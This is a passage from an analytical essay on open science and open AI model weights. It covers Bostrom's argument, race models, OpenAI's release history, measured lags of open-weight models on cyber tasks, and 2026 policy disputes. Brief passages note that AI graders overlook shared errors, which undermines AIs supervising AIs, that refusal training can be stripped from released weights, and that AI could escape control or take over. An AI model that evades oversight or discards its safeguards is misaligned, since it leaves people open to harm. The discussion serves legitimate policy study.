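Later evidence supports Bostrom's concern about similarity, though it gives little reason to think that secrecy would reduce it. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers that language models gave to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent expected from random choice. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

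In the larger set, models with the same base architecture agreed on errors 7.6 percentage points more often, and models from the same developer 6.6 points more often. These differences fit Bostrom's argument, but they are small compared with the roughly 30-point gap between average agreement and chance. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. Separate, secret projects may therefore produce less diversity than one would hope, and that diversity may shrink further as models improve.

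Kim and colleagues also tested using one model to grade others. The grader accepted wrong answers that matched its own mistakes, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer. Using AIs to supervise other AIs would raise a similar problem. Still, a wrong answer on a test is very different from an attempt to escape human control, and models may sometimes agree just because one wrong option is more plausible than the rest.

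Developers reuse what others release. By mid-2025, they had built more than 113,000 models on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and 27,000 on Meta's Llama, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*. A flaw in a base model could pass to many of the models built on it, although these counts don't measure how capable those models are or how many people use them.

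### Openness as a promise to share

Bostrom is more hopeful about how openness could affect developers' motives. If they expect to share fully in AI's benefits even after losing the race, they have less reason to put speed before safety and more reason to cooperate.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, put a promise of this kind into the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in the version where all capabilities are known and the leader's safety is Δ/e, its lead divided by enmity. Suppose that every firm pledges a share τ of its winnings to good causes. Let d be how bad a firm considers such a donation, from 0 (as good as winning the money itself) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The pledge reduces enmity to

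e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τd),

because the firms now compete for a smaller private prize. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. If the firms pledge half their winnings and d is 0.2, safety rises to 0.72, and the chance of disaster falls from 60 to 28 per cent.

Selfish firms might even agree to this. Bova and colleagues found that both firms in a typical two-firm race would gain by pledging everything if d was at most about 0.4. Firms also rarely wanted to withdraw after learning who was ahead. But a firm might still refuse to pay after it had won, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might be powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings against it.

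In this model, a credible promise to share the gains would reduce the pressure to rush without shortening anyone's lead or requiring any firm to publish its code. The argument from motives is therefore a weaker case for open science than it first appears.

The case for openness is stronger for goals and governance. Bostrom expects such openness to help projects whose aims appeal to many people, and to build trust between rivals. Since statements of good intentions are easy to make, his suggestions for aligning rivals' interests matter more. Developers could own shares in one another, run joint research ventures or let a neutral third party monitor their progress.

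Publishing science and code could help commit a laboratory to openness. The habit might become a norm, or the laboratory might make promises that it couldn't easily abandon. But such a promise is credible only if the laboratory can't close later, which would also prevent it from protecting the lead it may need for a safety pause. Bostrom notes that starting closed may leave more options if opening later is easier than closing later.

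From the beginning, OpenAI's leaders kept the option of withholding their work. Three weeks before the launch, Altman planned bylaws that would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. On 2 January 2016, in his reply to Scott Alexander's essay, Sutskever accepted that open-sourcing everything could help an unscrupulous person with overwhelming hardware to build an unsafe AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup". Brockman's draft for Wired also allowed OpenAI to withhold a dangerous technology, while promising to give away "all the benefits" of the research.

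OpenAI had adopted the "open first, closed later" policy before Bostrom's paper appeared. In February 2019 it released only a small version of its language model GPT-2, citing the risk of misuse. Larger versions followed in stages, and the full model that November. It released its next open language models in August 2025 (Jackson 2025, *OpenAI Launches GPT-OSS, Its First ‘Open’ AI Models Since 2019*). In between, it kept the parameters of stronger models such as GPT-4 private. Heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models* also contrasts the open models with the private ones.

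This history fits Sutskever's plan, but it equally fits a company protecting its commercial advantage, and Sutskever's stated reason for early openness was recruitment. OpenAI says it fulfils its mission by giving people broad access, including a free service with hundreds of millions of users. This spreads some of the benefits, but not power in the sense Musk described, because the company can change or withdraw the service.

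Musk sued OpenAI over its change from a non-profit into a for-profit company and lost in May 2026. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the jury found he had sued too late and didn't rule on whether OpenAI had broken its founding commitments. The verdict therefore doesn't settle how far such commitments can bind a laboratory.

Other companies have kept the same freedom to change course. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Alibaba withheld its most powerful new Qwen models after years of open releases, and Meta planned to keep some of its largest models proprietary. Meta then trained its open Glimmer models to learn from Muse Spark, a larger model it kept private, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026). Releases like these give outsiders useful technology but don't commit either company to sharing its most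 advanced systems.

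## How was the paper received, and does it apply to open model weights?

Bostrom wrote before companies released models in this way, and his first readers were also thinking about papers and code. In August 2016 Krakovna sorted his list into technical information, such as papers, data and source code, and strategic information, such as goals, forecasts and the membership of ethics boards. She read him as saying that strategic openness is probably good in both the short and the long term, while technical openness is good at first but may later intensify the race. Her summary simplifies his view, because he thought openness about capabilities had mixed effects.

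Krakovna then proposed finer rules for technical work. Papers and data matter more to other researchers than code does, and they are less dangerous because it is hard to rebuild a working system from them. Releasing all the code for a general AI would be extremely unsafe, since anyone with enough computing power could run it. But a lab could publish only the objective function, which specifies what the system optimises for, so that outsiders could check whether it reflected society's values. This assumes that a system's objective is written in readable code, whereas much of how a present-day language model behaves comes from its training and can't be determined by reading the code.

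*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) cited both Bostrom and Krakovna on the need to choose what to open as AI becomes more capable. All three authors worked at OpenAI, and their main interest was trust between companies. A company that can't tell whether its rivals are behaving responsibly has less reason to do so itself. They suggested that labs explain their release decisions, admit outside visitors and open particular systems to detailed scrutiny. Rivals could do this in small steps, so that none risked much at once.

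Askell and colleagues also questioned whether the race has an end. Companies might just keep trying to stay ahead of one another. They would still be tempted to hurry, but a lab that paused for safety might be able to catch up later. That is much less likely if the first superintelligence ends the race.

### What released weights give away

Neither Krakovna's list nor Bostrom's included a trained model's parameters, or weights. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model and train it further. But the developer may keep the training code and data private, so recipients won't necessarily learn how to build the next model.

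Scott Alexander, who had criticized OpenAI's plans in 2015, returned to the subject in August 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He wrote that he and other early critics "didn't know about compute, training, or scaling yet". They had expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, letting anyone with a copy become a leading lab. He finds the present situation less frightening because people can use an open model but not improve on it.

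That last claim is a little too strong, since developers have adapted open models many thousands of times. But they mostly can't train a much stronger successor, because that takes far more computing power. The explanation also fits Alexander's essay better than Bostrom's paper, which had already considered that computing power might matter more than ideas.

Still, not all of Bostrom's argument about open science carries over to open weights. Openness in his sense would give a rival the methods, whereas a release of weights gives everyone a finished product and may leave the methods secret. It therefore does less to help a rival overtake the leader and more to help people who only want to use the model, including some who want to do harm.

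The 2016 paper says little about such misuse beyond its exception for code with mainly destructive uses. In an interview that Coda Story published in autumn 2025, Bostrom said that Meta's open models had been good so far, but that at some point such models would give real help to people developing weapons of mass destruction. A developer can train its model to refuse those requests, but anyone who has the weights can easily remove that training. Bostrom warned that beyond some level of ability, open release might just democratise mass destruction.

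Bostrom also repeated the argument about races, with 10 or 20 competing groups and "a year or two" of training and testing instead of the six months in his paper's example. His interviewer had asked about the danger of putting so much power in the hands of a few people, which Bostrom didn't address in the published version, though the editors had condensed it. He also used "open" to mean a field with many competitors, which can exist even if none of them publishes anything.

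### How far open models are behind

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in cyber ability. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, and on simulated networks that they had to attack from start to finish. A full attack on one of these networks requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

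The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the same leading open model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, on a wider range of abilities and found a larger gap overall than on cyber tasks.

| Open model | Test | Closed model at a similar level | Gap between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
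| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

Bostrom gives the example of control work that takes six months. With the 2025 gap, a closed lab could have paused to do this work and finished before open models reached its level, or just as they did. With the 2026 gap, it would finish between one month before they caught up and two months after.

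But Bostrom was writing about a lab's lead over its nearest rival, and a closed lab's nearest rival is usually another closed lab. In AISI's tests, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex performed about equally well. Two months later, each company had a model that made one of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen. Either lab would probably have lost its place by pausing for six months, even if open models hadn't existed, so openness can't be the only cause of short leads. Release dates are also a poor guide to what a lab has in private, and hacking is only one of the abilities that would matter for superintelligence.

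The cyber gap changed quickly during 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it above GLM-5.2 but well below the latest closed models. In tests on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never produced the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best closed models produced one for an average of 20 flaws.

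By September an American developer had reported that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, cited this as a reason to stop assuming that Chinese models are safely six months behind in cyber capabilities. But a five-month lag is within the range AISI had already measured. AISI had left it uncertain whether open models could repeat the closed labs' jump in April, and the example is better evidence that they could than that the gap has disappeared.

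Open developers may keep up partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), a senior White House official accused Moonshot of using distillation to train Kimi K3. The House committees say that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models. If so, a lab can keep its papers, code and weights secret and still lose part of its lead by selling access to its product, a possibility that Bostrom's list of things to share doesn't cover.

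Computing power has the opposite effect. Dario Amodei argued in a July statement for Anthropic that distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the leaders but not past them, because they lack the chips. He has campaigned for chip controls and competes with these companies, so he isn't neutral. But Webster (2026) also writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that limited access to chips makes it hard for Chinese start-ups to serve their users while training new models. An open release lets customers supply the hardware, and it attracts investors and talented staff. This fits Mladenovic and colleagues' finding that developers who are behind have more reason to be open.

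### Attackers and defenders

Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models at a much lower price, and the Trump administration considered acting against Chinese open models. A group of companies replied on 24 July 2026 with a public letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face were among the first to sign. Google and OpenAI had joined by 27 July, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

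The signatories argue that open weights let a hospital or a small firm adapt an advanced model without training one from scratch or depending on a supplier. They admit that nobody can control weights after release. But they argue that closed models can fail too, in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They also argue that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of comparable ability.

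AISI, which has no product to sell, agrees with some of this: certain kinds of safety research require the weights, and the provider of an open model can't alter or withdraw the copies users already have. Alexander goes further and thinks open weights may be the only way for a person to truly own an AI. Such ownership is closer to what Musk wanted in 2015 than a free OpenAI account is.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) turned the point about defenders into a model. Withholding an AI delays only those who can't get something equally good elsewhere. A state or a rich criminal group may steal the weights, distil the model or use a foreign one, while the volunteers who maintain public software may have to wait. If capable attackers find substitutes faster than defenders, withholding gives the attackers more time with the technology than the defenders get.

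Suppose a group finds substitutes at an average rate of λ per year. The chance that it still has none after t years is

e^(−λt),

which is also the share of the model's usefulness that an immediate release would add for that group at that date. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. Opportunistic attackers, who have little money or skill, would hardly ever find a substitute, so their rate is close to zero.

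| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Still without one after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 1.05 years | 39% |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers | Very long | Nearly 100% |

If the model is equally useful to everyone, releasing it helps defenders more than sophisticated attackers, but it helps opportunistic attackers most. This is one reason Commey doesn't conclude that labs should release their models. A lab might accept that a foreign intelligence service will get the capability anyway and still not want to give it to everybody else.

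The model may also be more useful for attack than for defence. Commey gives a case in which attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but gain five times as much from the model. After a year, release has still added slightly more to the attackers' capability than to the defenders' (0.68 units against 0.61). Amodei similarly worries that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute. He therefore rejects the letter's assumption that broad access favours defenders, and wants developers to test for such dangers before release.

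Commey also considers a middle course, in which selected defenders get the model before the public does. Z.ai came close to this in August, when it held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). An expert quoted by Baptista and Chen knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving safety as its reason for such a delay. But in Commey's baseline, selected defenders need about five months on average to put a model to use. Even if they had received GLM-5.3 on the first day of the delay, his formula gives them only a 9 per cent chance of being ready before both the public release and the attackers. With a six-month delay, the chance would be 60 per cent.

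When Commey tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions, open weights with removable safeguards came out best in 44 per cent of them, early access for defenders in 31 per cent, permanent control in 18 per cent and release with minimal restrictions in 7 per cent. These figures aren't probabilities. Narrower ranges for the assumptions cut the share for permanent control to 8 per cent, and wider ones raised it to 32 per cent.

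The model also starts after a lab has built its AI, so it leaves out the race that worried Bostrom. It takes the harm from a catastrophe as an input, and someone who shares Bostrom's concern for the whole future of humanity would set that value very high. They could accept everything Commey says about delay and still want to withhold the weights.

### Anthropic, China and Washington

Anthropic was the best-known company that didn't sign the letter. Amodei said the company had never advocated a ban on open weights and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American companies from using open models would do nothing about misuse, because terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

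The obvious objection is that Anthropic sells closed models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, saw a risk of regulatory capture, where safety rules protect the largest companies from competition. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found it odd that an industry accused of training on pirated books should complain when others copy its outputs. It added that Amodei's concern about China may be right as American policy but isn't a safety argument. That is partly fair, because his fear of a stronger authoritarian state is about who holds power, which Bostrom would put under the political problem. But the proposal to test every capable model doesn't depend on that fear. Many who signed the letter also have commercial interests. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that open models run on.

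Alexander pointed out that if all open models will soon be dangerous at hacking, Anthropic's stated support for those without dangerous capabilities may not amount to much. He advises waiting, because he expects open weights to cause some serious but limited harm, after which governments will ban them. He would rather save political effort for the risk of an AI takeover, which might come without warning. He accepts that AI could improve so fast that the first biological attack is a catastrophe, but he thinks this is unlikely.

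A ban after the first disaster would stop new releases but couldn't recall the copies people already had. It might also be slow to come. The House committees cite public reports that an attacker used a DeepSeek model to help breach several large South Korean banks in September and October 2026. Two months later the United States still hadn't restricted such models, although a large attack in the United States might have a different effect.

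China's government hasn't settled the matter either. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for open source and openness, but also for security, controllability and better protection against loss of control. Webster reads this as an unresolved tension. Officials could have stopped the release of Kimi K3 and evidently didn't think it too risky. Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests might change their minds. He doubts that fear of dissidents would, because the state already watches its internet closely and the most capable models can need hardware worth millions of dollars.

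Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the White House planned in August to exempt open models from its voluntary review of advanced AI. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, described the exemption as covering models made by American companies. The exemption may spare small developers some trouble, but it is hard to justify for the most capable models. A company can correct or withdraw a closed model after release, whereas a review of open weights has to happen before release to be of much use.

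In a story that The Jerusalem Post carried as *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, Reuters reported on 18 November that officials were considering a rule requiring American companies to reveal which Chinese models they use. Reuters said the aim was to discourage reliance on these models without new restrictions. Two days later the House committees published their findings, and their recommendations included building an American alternative and tracking which models companies run. By 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).
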